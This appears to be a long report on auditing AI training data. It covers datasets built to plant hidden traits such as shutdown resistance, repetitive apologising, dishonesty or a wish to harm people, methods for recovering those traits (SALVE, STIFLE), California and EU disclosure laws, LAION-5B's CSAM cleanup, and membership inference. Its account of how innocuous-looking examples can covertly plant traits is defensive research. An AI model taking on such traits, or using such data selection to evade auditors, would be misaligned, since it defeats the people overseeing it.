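An auditor who gets access to a training set will probably read some of it, or have a model read it. Ye and colleagues tested how much an auditor can learn this way. They used automated searches to produce 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but make a model do something unexpected. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

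Machine-learning researchers looked at 64 of these datasets and, for each one, tried to pick a behaviour it caused from a list of eight. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours and any of those counted as correct. A version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time.

The human readers saw ten examples by default and looked at more in only 35% of trials, so few of them read a whole dataset. GPT-5.6 gained much of its advantage by answering "resisting shutdown", which was true of two-thirds of the datasets. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the people 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. The datasets also came from a search that favoured those that were hard to predict, so ordinary data should be easier to predict.

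Ordinary examples can also produce a hidden effect when nobody selected them for it. Ye and colleagues cite business-skills data that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out to make the model more dishonest.

Reading examples more carefully may not help much when the data was chosen by logit-linear selection. The bread pair is a good example of how to store bread, and an auditor would be right to approve it. It becomes part of a hidden effect when the dataset also contains thousands of other pairs biased in the same direction. Syla and Li conclude that audits have to consider the combined effect of a dataset as well as its individual examples.

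### Recovering the hidden prompt

Hu and colleagues developed a method, SALVE, that looks at the examples together. It relies on a simple observation. If a model wrote a dataset under some system prompt, that prompt should predict the dataset better than any other. So instead of adjusting the model's weights to fit the data, one can leave the weights alone and look for the system prompt that fits best:

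$$\max_s \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(r_i \mid p_i, s)$$

Here the dataset has $n$ examples, $p_i$ and $r_i$ are the prompt and response of example $i$, and $P$ is the probability that the unchanged model assigns to the response. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and unfiltered responses, the original prompt is the best solution. Real datasets are finite and filtered, and nobody can search every possible text, so SALVE searches for a good approximation in three steps.

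1. Train a "soft prompt", a set of 128 vectors that take the place of the system prompt. These don't correspond to words, so ordinary gradient-based training can adjust them.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt. The model then tries to put the vectors into words.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time. The method samples many possible next sentences, tests how well each resulting prompt predicts 256 training examples, and continues from the best four.

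The researchers tested SALVE on number lists from teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One recovered prompt for cats described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When the researchers gave the model the recovered prompts as instructions, it chose the right animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts.

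Seven other prompt optimisers never named the animal. In one, GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts and received their scores. Its prompts were sensible descriptions of a number puzzle, but they did not fit the data any better. Others searched with gradients and found strings that fit better but were gibberish, so a prompt can capture some of the hidden signal even when a reader can learn nothing from it.

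Methods other than SALVE also succeeded. An earlier method called LARGO, which also trains a soft prompt and asks the model to describe it in words, named the animal in 17 of 20 runs. Replacing the sentence-by-sentence search with picking the best of many attempts gave the right animal in 18 runs. Asking the model to describe what the vectors mean seems to be the important part.

Hu and colleagues also ran SALVE on their selected Tulu pairs. An auditing model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training on the data would change a model. A judge then checked whether any guess matched the real trait. For almost all of the five models, at least one run in three produced a prompt that scored well. Prompts recovered from random pairs were nearly always generic and scored close to zero. Because of this difference, an auditor who didn't know what to look for could still see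 that something was odd.

The recovered text can be hard to interpret. One prompt from the sycophancy data contained a promise to only compliment the user, followed by a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". The mention of carbs came from the model rather than the data. An auditor would need several runs to tell which parts come from the data.

### What SALVE needs, and where it is untested

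SALVE requires the training examples and a model whose weights are available, because the first step computes gradients. It doesn't require the student model trained on those examples. For number lists, Hu and colleagues used the model that had written them, which an auditor might not be able to identify. For selected pairs, other models also worked. Outsiders could therefore run SALVE on published data such as Olmo 3's, but only OpenAI or Anthropic could run it on the private data behind ChatGPT or Claude.

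Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets deliberately built to have hidden effects, most of them based on a real system prompt. They still recovered traits after mixing in unrelated data. But a company's post-training set may have several accidental effects and no single prompt that describes them, and SALVE may then find only the most obvious one. If SALVE found nothing, that would be weak evidence that the dataset is safe.

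Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, requires several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. They train the same base model separately on each and record how its weights change. The skills differ from task to task, but the teacher's hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. They estimate its direction as

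$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ plays down the directions in which the datasets disagree. Exaggerating what remains made the student mention its teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The formula always returns some direction, though, so someone still has to check whether it represents a trait. Like SALVE's main tests, these used animals.

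Both methods require the data itself, because a description may not reveal how the examples were selected. Hu and colleagues chose their set to make models want to harm people, but the description "25,000 preference pairs from Tulu 2.5" would fit a random sample of the same size just as accurately.

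## California's AB 2013 and the EU summary: what developers must disclose

Two laws now make developers publish a description of their training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. The European Union's AI Act requires a longer form, and regulators gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026. Outsiders can learn from these documents which broad kinds of data a developer uses, but they would learn almost nothing about a deliberate change to that data, such as OpenAI's goblin filter.

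### Twelve topics

AB 2013 is now section 3111 of the California Civil Code. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid. The developer must post the documentation on its own website before releasing a system and before each "substantial modification". Retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes the system's functions or performance (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law applies to small companies and open models too. It exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

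AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so.

OpenAI's disclosure, the *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all its systems in five short paragraphs. xAI (2025) put its disclosure at the end of a document about catastrophic risks.

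| What the law asks for | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, synthetic data | Public internet data, third parties, users, contractors, internal data |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Helps systems understand language and the world | Helps build "truth-seeking" models and speed up science |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens |
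| Types of data points | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | No description beyond tokens |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data may be copyrighted | Public-domain data, and data xAI has the rights to use |
| Purchases and licences | Some data comes through partnerships | Bought or licensed certain datasets |
| Personal and aggregate consumer information (two topics) | Some data may include both | May include both incidentally |
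| Cleaning, processing or other modification, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy | Yes, to help with pretraining, RL and fine-tuning |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and continuing | From March 2023, and continuing |
| When it first used the data | 2021 | A training start date for each model |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

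Neither company names any dataset, publisher or website. xAI also avoids saying whether its data includes material protected by copyright, which the law requires developers to disclose. It says instead that it has the necessary rights.

xAI's start dates are the most useful detail in either document. Grok 3, Grok 4 and two other models all began training in about September 2024, so they may share a pretraining run. Grok 4.1 began in about May 2025. All the models on the list therefore started before Musk announced the plan to rewrite the corpus that June, although xAI could have added rewritten text at a later stage.

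Anthropic's first summary was similar to OpenAI's. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both as broad and well short of dataset-specific detail. The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), expects many other developers to base their own summaries on these two. If they do, and the state doesn't object, vague summaries will become normal.

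### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California before the law took effect. In January 2026 it asked a federal court to block enforcement against it while the case continued, in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

xAI argues that its choice of datasets is a trade secret. It says developers spend heavily on finding good data that their rivals lack, so forcing them to reveal it takes their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. In an example from the complaint, reported in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire an important dataset if it learned that xAI was using it.

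xAI also makes a free-speech argument. It says the law compels it to speak and should face strict scrutiny, a test that a law passes only if it serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to that purpose. Consumers, in xAI's view, care how a model performs and have little use for technical details about its data. Finally, the company calls the law unconstitutionally vague, because it doesn't make clear which datasets it covers or how much detail is enough.

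California replies that a less demanding test applies because the summaries are factual information about a product. It says the summaries help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases or limitations might come from. It also points out that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish.

That is a strong reply, because xAI had already posted a disclosure that revealed very little. But xAI's worry about what California might demand later has some basis. The law requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners" of their datasets, which a regulator could reasonably read as requiring names, and its list of twelve topics is explicitly incomplete.

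On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they inform people who are choosing an AI model. A consumer might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medical questions. Bernal therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

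xAI's vagueness claim also failed at this stage, partly because the company used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

But the ruling was only preliminary. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, though not a likelihood, and that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers. The less the summaries contain, the weaker California's argument that they help anyone, and xAI could offer its own summary as evidence.

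xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Developers still have to comply in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the case in the lower court. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the decision may not settle whether it is constitutional.

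The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. In a brief filed in July and summarised on its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the judges instead apply strict scrutiny and strike down AB 2013. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten fewer laws.

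### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright owners enforce their rights. According to the Act's preamble, it should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the rules and tests how well developers have followed them.

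The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The template is a six-page document with three sections:

- **General information:** the developer, the model and any model it was built from; the types of data, each with a size range; the languages; and the date of the newest data.
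- **Data sources:** public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
- **Data processing:** how the developer respects copyright opt-outs, how it removes illegal content, and an optional box for other information.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more informative than the company's California page. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and confirms that OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. It also names three models that generated synthetic training data: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both had the goblin habit, so outsiders have good reason to look for traces of it in GPT-6 Astra.

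Other answers are much less specific. The form asks for a summary of the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI lists only kinds of website, such as legal resources and "region-specific portals". It also dates its crawled data from about March 2013, but in its California summary it says it began collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may refer to old pages in an archive, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document.

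The form can reveal that a developer has added training data. When SpaceXAI updated its Grok summary in August 2026, it disclosed that it had trained Grok 4.6 partly on anonymised records of how people worked in Cursor, a coding tool.

### How developers have filled it in

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template. They scored these five documents on up to 242 points, grouped into transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

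The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. In answer to one yes-or-no question about the data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations" on personal information. But the document wasn't labelled as an AI Act summary, so Microsoft may not have intended it as one.

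A developer can score high without revealing much. Bria, which makes an image model, received an A for usefulness, but it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data. The researchers also couldn't compare the answers with the actual training sets.

The large developers began to publish disclosures as enforcement approached. By July, Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* could compare entries for 11 models, including ones from Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The size ranges were almost useless for comparing the models, because six were in the top range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, including both Grok 4.5 and an open model with only 3 billion weights. Google's summary answered three of the six questions about sources. All the figures come from the developers, and nobody has audited them.

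Changes to the summaries can also be hard to follow. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is marked as version 1 and last updated on 29 July, but Maynard had already included a GPT-5.5 summary in a comparison completed by 23 July. OpenAI apparently revised the document without changing its version number, so only someone who had saved the earlier copy could see what changed.

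### Scores on data

The most detailed comparison of what companies disclose is a voluntary one, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The fall doesn't only reflect greater secrecy, because the researchers also replaced many indicators and made several stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

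Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how the company acquired it, including its five largest sources of each kind. Five cover its properties, such as its size and the mix of languages and subjects. Companies tended to score poorly on both groups. The other three cover how the company processed the data, why it did so, and exactly how it carried out each step.

These scores date from December 2025, before AB 2013 took effect and before the large developers had filed EU summaries, so they don't measure the effect of either law. They show that a commercial developer can disclose far more than OpenAI or xAI does. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may care more about where the data came from than people who use a chatbot at home do.

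### A missing 2%

Suppose a developer's model, trained on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, gives unwelcome answers about a political dispute. The developer deletes the pages that seem responsible, which total 300 billion tokens (2% of the corpus), and retrains the model. The table shows whether the developer would have to change its public disclosures.

| Question | Would the answer change? |
|---|---|
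| California: sources or owners | Only if a source named in the summary disappeared completely |
| California: number of data points | No; 15 and 14.7 trillion are both "trillions" |
| California: cleaning, processing or other modification, and its purpose | Possibly, but the developer need not state what it deleted or how much |
| EU: amount of text | No; both totals are above 10 trillion |
| EU: most relevant domain names | Only if the developer names websites and removed a major one |
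| EU: removal of illegal content | Only if the deleted pages were illegal |
| EU: other information about processing | The developer can leave this blank |
| Transparency Index: methods, purpose and techniques of processing | Yes, if the developer answered fully, but participation is voluntary |

Deleting 2% of the corpus would change the size range reported in the EU form only if the corpus originally had between 10 and about 10.2 trillion tokens, just above the 10-trillion boundary. Readers could not reliably detect the deletion from any required field.

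California's question about modification comes closest, because deleting pages is a modification, and the developer must state its purpose. But OpenAI's existing statement that it processes data to improve "performance and accuracy" would arguably already cover the deletion. A developer that considers the old answers wrong could sincerely describe deleting their sources as improving accuracy. The law has no rule on how specific the stated purpose must be.

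If the retraining materially changed the model, AB 2013 would require documentation for the new version, but the developer could post the same text again. If the developer had deleted the pages before the first release, outsiders would have no earlier summary for comparison. OpenAI also states in the GPT-6 Astra form that its answers about the types and quantities of data apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle.

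OpenAI, for example, left its goblin filter out of the form for GPT-6 Astra, about four months after announcing the filter. The form mentioned filtering for quality, safety, duplicates, personal information, piracy and illegal content, and OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the optional box about other processing. The omission doesn't break the EU rule, because content about goblins is legal and the box is optional. But anyone who relied on the form would not know that the filter had existed.

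It would be better to ask developers what share of the data each filter removed and by what test. O'Brien and colleagues published such figures for Deep Ignorance. The answer would reveal the missing 2% without naming a dataset that a rival could buy. A developer could still avoid revealing it by listing the deletion under a broad heading such as "low quality", or by not collecting the pages in the first place.

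### How much to require

The trade-secret argument is strongest for the names of unusual sources and the exact proportions of a training mix, because a competitor could copy both. It is weaker for a developer's removal of pages about a political dispute, because knowing about the removal would do little to help a competitor build a better model.

Developers also have security reasons to withhold some details. In the same document as its data disclosure, xAI reserves the right to redact safety information to protect the public and national security. A full list of the papers removed by a bioweapons filter would show an attacker what to read, and a list of crawled websites could show someone where to plant misleading pages. But neither risk justifies hiding that a filter exists or roughly how much it removes.

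A second California bill, AB 412, would demand much more of developers than AB 2013 does. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to give them a required list of materials, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. Producing such lists would be difficult because a web page often doesn't identify who owns its text and images. If each unanswered request counted as one violation, 10,000 of them would cost at least $10 million, which OpenAI could afford but a small laboratory probably could not.

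OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California legislators in December 2025 that developers shouldn't have to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training set (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). He pointed to the company's agreements with news organisations such as the Associated Press. Those agreements do little to help an illustrator who has no deal and wants to know whether a model was trained on their drawings.

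The burden argument is much weaker against AB 2013, which OpenAI answered in five paragraphs. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law "modest on its face".

Supporters of greater disclosure say companies shouldn't decide what the public may know about their products, as a lawyer for the Knight Institute argues in its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. In Europe, 38 organisations of creators and rights holders have complained that the AI Act's rules don't give them enough information to exercise their rights, according to Maynard.

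The public knows about the goblin filter, and about Anthropic's training on scenarios that resembled its blackmail test, because the companies chose to disclose them. Neither law clearly required these disclosures. For example, both require developers to say whether they used synthetic data, but not whether that data imitated a safety test.

Some of this conflict would disappear if developers gave the details to an auditor in confidence and published only a summary. The auditor could then read the list of deleted pages without revealing it to competitors. xAI already says that it may show unredacted safety information to vetted testers and government agencies. The auditor would still need evidence that the dataset on the developer's servers was the one used to train the model, a technical problem that neither law addresses.

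## What outsiders can learn from a published dataset or from a model alone

A published dataset can reveal changes that the summaries required by California and the EU would not, such as a developer deleting 2% of its corpus. In 2023 a researcher found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of image links, and in 2024 its makers reissued it without them. Outsiders could check both the fault and most of the correction. When the data is private, outsiders have to infer what was in it from the model. They can sometimes show that a particular text was in the training set, but showing that something was taken out is much harder.

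### LAION-5B, withdrawn and reissued

LAION-5B contained about 5.8 billion captions, each with a link to an image on the web. The non-profit LAION assembled it, and Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on parts of it.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), mainly by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from images. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can look for matches without seeing the pictures. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to those already found, and outside organisations verified the new candidates.

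The search covered more than 32 million entries. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that it found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers thought even the confirmed number was probably "a significant undercount". LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023.

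LAION (2024) describes the repair. The group obtained 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, and more from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against tampering. It removed all 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but it is one only for images that those organisations already knew about in July 2024. Many of the links were probably dead by then, so the number of working links to known images was lower. The figure can still be an undercount of all abuse images, because images that nobody had reported would not match any list, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

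LAION also removed millions of links to other sexual images, about 65 million in one new version and 176 million in a stricter one. Both versions contain only entries from the original, so anyone who kept the old list can compare it with a new one to find the removed links and delete them from their own copy. The 2,236 illegal links are mixed in with millions of legal ones, so an outsider can see everything LAION removed but can't tell which links were illegal, and the comparison doesn't produce a directory of abuse images.

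Anyone with both public lists can also compare them to find changes that LAION's account doesn't cover. The reissued dataset has 5,526,641,167 entries, over 250 million fewer than the original, and the removals described above account for at most 176 million of the difference.

Reissuing the list did not change models that had already been trained on the old one. It also couldn't erase existing copies, because no central authority hosts the images, as Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out. It was also unclear which image generators had been trained on LAION's data. OpenAI told reporters it did not use LAION (Fortune, 2023), but outsiders had no dataset in which to check this.

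### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference is the usual way to investigate a model whose training data isn't public. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a privacy risk. One of the paper's tests used hospital discharge records, where just being in the dataset may be sensitive.

The method relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trained on. It has three steps:

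1. Score the text by how well the model predicts it.
2. Score other texts that the model definitely hasn't seen.
3. Set a threshold that few of the unseen texts pass, such as 1%, and flag any text that passes it.

One common score is perplexity. For a text of $L$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_L$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity counts as evidence that the model trained on the text.

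However, some texts are easy to predict anyway. A standard legal disclaimer will have low perplexity even if the model has never seen that copy of it. Better tests therefore subtract the text's score under a reference model, which is a similar model that did not train on the text.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measures how much this helps under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers repeated the midtraining of a small OLMo 2 model with 7,814 extra documents mixed in, each chosen at random from a pair of similar type, length and difficulty. The original model released by Ai2 was trained on the same data apart from these additions, so it was an almost perfect reference.

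In 85.4% of pairs where the model saw the included document once, its predictions improved more on that document than on its partner. The effect is real but small compared with the ordinary variation between documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test identified 3.8% of the documents the model had trained on. Tests that used no reference model identified at most 1.6%.

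Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 documents with the better test, and the model trained on 200 of them. The test flags about 8 of those 200, along with 998 (1%) of the other 99,800, so more than 99 in 100 flags are false alarms. If the model had trained on half of the 100,000, the same test would flag 1,900 documents correctly and 500 wrongly, and 79% of the flags would be right. So the auditor can't tell how far to trust a flag without some idea of how many of the documents were in the training set, which the audit was supposed to find out.

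Repetition makes a document much easier to detect. When the researchers included scientific papers eight times, they detected about 79% of them at the 1% threshold, though this figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs.

### Results on other models

Researchers often summarise these tests with a number called AUC, the probability that a text from the training set scores higher than an unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

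*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. It matched the seen and unseen texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The best tests averaged 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect, and detection was no better overall at 32 billion weights than at 13 billion.

Deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts changed the AUC of some tests by up to 0.42. Earlier studies may have looked successful for this reason. Many compared old Wikipedia articles with ones written after the model's training, and a simple classifier can often tell those apart by the events they mention, without using the model. *CheckMIABench* (2026) first confirmed that such classifiers could not tell its two groups of texts apart, then found that existing tests had limited success on the Pythia models.

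The tests might have failed because they used little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one that used far more in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models on different random subsets of web text to learn how each text's score changes when a model has seen it. The AUC was still below 0.7 for models that had seen each text only once, as is common in large training runs. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained it on half the data twice instead of all the data once.

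Testing many documents together works far better than testing them one at a time. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. With a more realistic reference, the public checkpoint from before midtraining, reaching the same chance took 87 pairs.

The comparison documents have to be of the same kind as the documents being tested. Training on some scientific papers also improved the model's predictions of papers it had never seen, and this improvement was nearly twice the additional gain from seeing a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, more than 99.9% of trials wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers. Adding more papers doesn't fix this kind of error.

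### Why a high score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests won't solve the problem. An author who accuses a developer of training on their text has to show that the model would be unlikely to behave this way without that text. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the text, so they can't work out how often the test would produce a false accusation.

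In one thought experiment, J.K. Rowling chose the hero's name at random from a list, so the books could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. A developer deletes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its corpus and trains a model on the rest. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data still includes encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A test that compares these probabilities would therefore implicate a developer who had removed the books completely.

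Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had found a similar weakness. The tests often wrongly flagged examples that closely resembled training examples, and a company under audit could point to those errors to discredit the auditor.

Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence instead. A publisher can hide a random string, called a canary, in a web page and later check how the model ranks it among all the strings the publisher might have chosen. If the model never trained on the page, the chance that the real string lands in the top $k$ of $N$ candidates is at most $k/N$, so its chance of ranking first out of 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. A publisher can also watermark its text by slightly favouring certain words, then look for the same preference in the model's output. Finally, anyone can try to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive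 passage from a short prompt.

These methods give a sound basis for an accusation, but the first two work only for publishers who prepared before the developer collected their pages. Extraction needs no preparation but works only on text the model has memorised.

### A framework for controlling errors

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, try to put a limit on the number of false accusations. They divide each document into passages, combine several scores for each passage, and give extra weight to passages with strong evidence, since a model may remember only part of a document. They then compare the document's total with the totals of $n$ documents known to be unseen. If $b$ of those score at least as high, the document's p-value is

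$$p = \frac{1+b}{n+1}$$

If two of 99 unseen documents score at least as high as the target, $p$ is 0.03. If the unseen documents are a fair comparison, a target that was also unseen would get a value this low at most 3% of the time.

An auditor can use these scores to test whether the model trained on one document, to test whether a whole collection scores differently from unseen documents, or to list the documents in the collection that the model appears to have trained on. For the list, the framework limits the expected share of wrongly listed documents, for example to 10%.

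On scientific papers and a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the method identified 15.6% of the training papers at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 4.2% for perplexity. When half the papers in a collection came from the training set, the method detected a difference in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100, but it could identify fewer than 10% of the training papers in them. It could identify about 75% of the medical questions and answers that a model had been trained on twice during fine-tuning.

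The guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the scores of the unseen comparison documents are statistically interchangeable with the scores the target documents would have if they were also unseen. Niu and colleagues prove that if the real situation differs from this ideal by $\delta$, the limit on errors rises by at most $\delta$, but an auditor of a closed model has no good way to measure $\delta$. In Niu and colleagues' own medical test, using too many long answers for comparison pushed the share of false accusations above 10% in one setting. The Harry Potter books would break the assumption badly, because few unseen books have as many web pages about them.

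The auditor also needs token probabilities from the model and some documents whose status is already known. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply these, so the method is not entirely independent of the company being audited.

### Presence, removal and proportions

Evidence that a text is missing from the training data is harder to get. A low score, like the retraining test for missing knowledge, can't distinguish a text the developer filtered out from one it never collected. The model may also have trained on the text and kept little trace of it. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents the model saw in roughly the first sixth of midtraining had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. The best single-threshold test described above also missed most of the documents the model had seen, so a negative result is very weak evidence that a document was absent.

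A high score doesn't mean that a filter failed, either, as the Harry Potter example shows. To confirm OpenAI's goblin filter this way, an outsider would also need a list of the examples it removed.

An auditor might try to estimate proportions by counting flags. If the model trained on a share $\pi$ of some large collection, the test with a 3.8% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate should flag a share

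$$f = 0.038\pi + 0.01(1-\pi)$$

If it flags 2.4% of the documents, $\pi$ is 50%. But if the true false-positive rate is 1.5% instead of 1%, the same result means $\pi$ is only 39%. A small mismatch in the comparison documents could easily cause an error of that size. Even a correct estimate of $\pi$ would give only the share of the collection that the developer used. It wouldn't show whether the collection made up 1% of the training corpus or 20%, or how often the developer repeated it.

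A model's general skill in a subject is also an unreliable guide to the subject's share of the training data. In the OLMo 2 experiment, scientific papers made up about 90% of the added text, and the model improved most at predicting scientific papers. But it improved less on edited Wikipedia pages than on ordinary ones, even though it had received more text of the edited kind.

If a developer deleted one side of a political argument from its corpus, these tests might show that the other side's pages were still there, but they couldn't show what the balance had been before the deletion.

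### What each level of access allows

| What the outsider has | What it can show about the training data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Passages the model can repeat; traces of a watermark | Nearly everything the model doesn't repeat |
| Token probabilities | Results of membership tests; the rank of a canary | Whether a low score means removal; the proportions of the corpus |
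| Weights | All of the above; how quickly missing knowledge returns with retraining | Which examples produced the weights |
| A sample from the developer | Real examples and their format | Whether the rest of the data is similar |
| The full dataset | Contents and proportions; removals, if there is an earlier version | What the developer discarded earlier; whether the model trained on this dataset |

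In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much some of these levels help an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, what they could see of a model and how many queries they could make.

Whether more queries or access to the model's internals helped more depended on the task. More queries helped much more for estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups. When the developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input, access to the classifier's internal layers helped most, and an auditor who saw only its final decisions did no better than guessing. For detecting lies by language models, 100 replies with access to one internal layer worked slightly better on average than 3,000 replies without it.

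None of these tasks involved finding out what was in a training set, and Goyal and colleagues leave the study of access to weights and training data for later work. They cite an earlier experiment in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, and a team that could only query the model failed. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, we can't tell from this comparison how much the data contributed.

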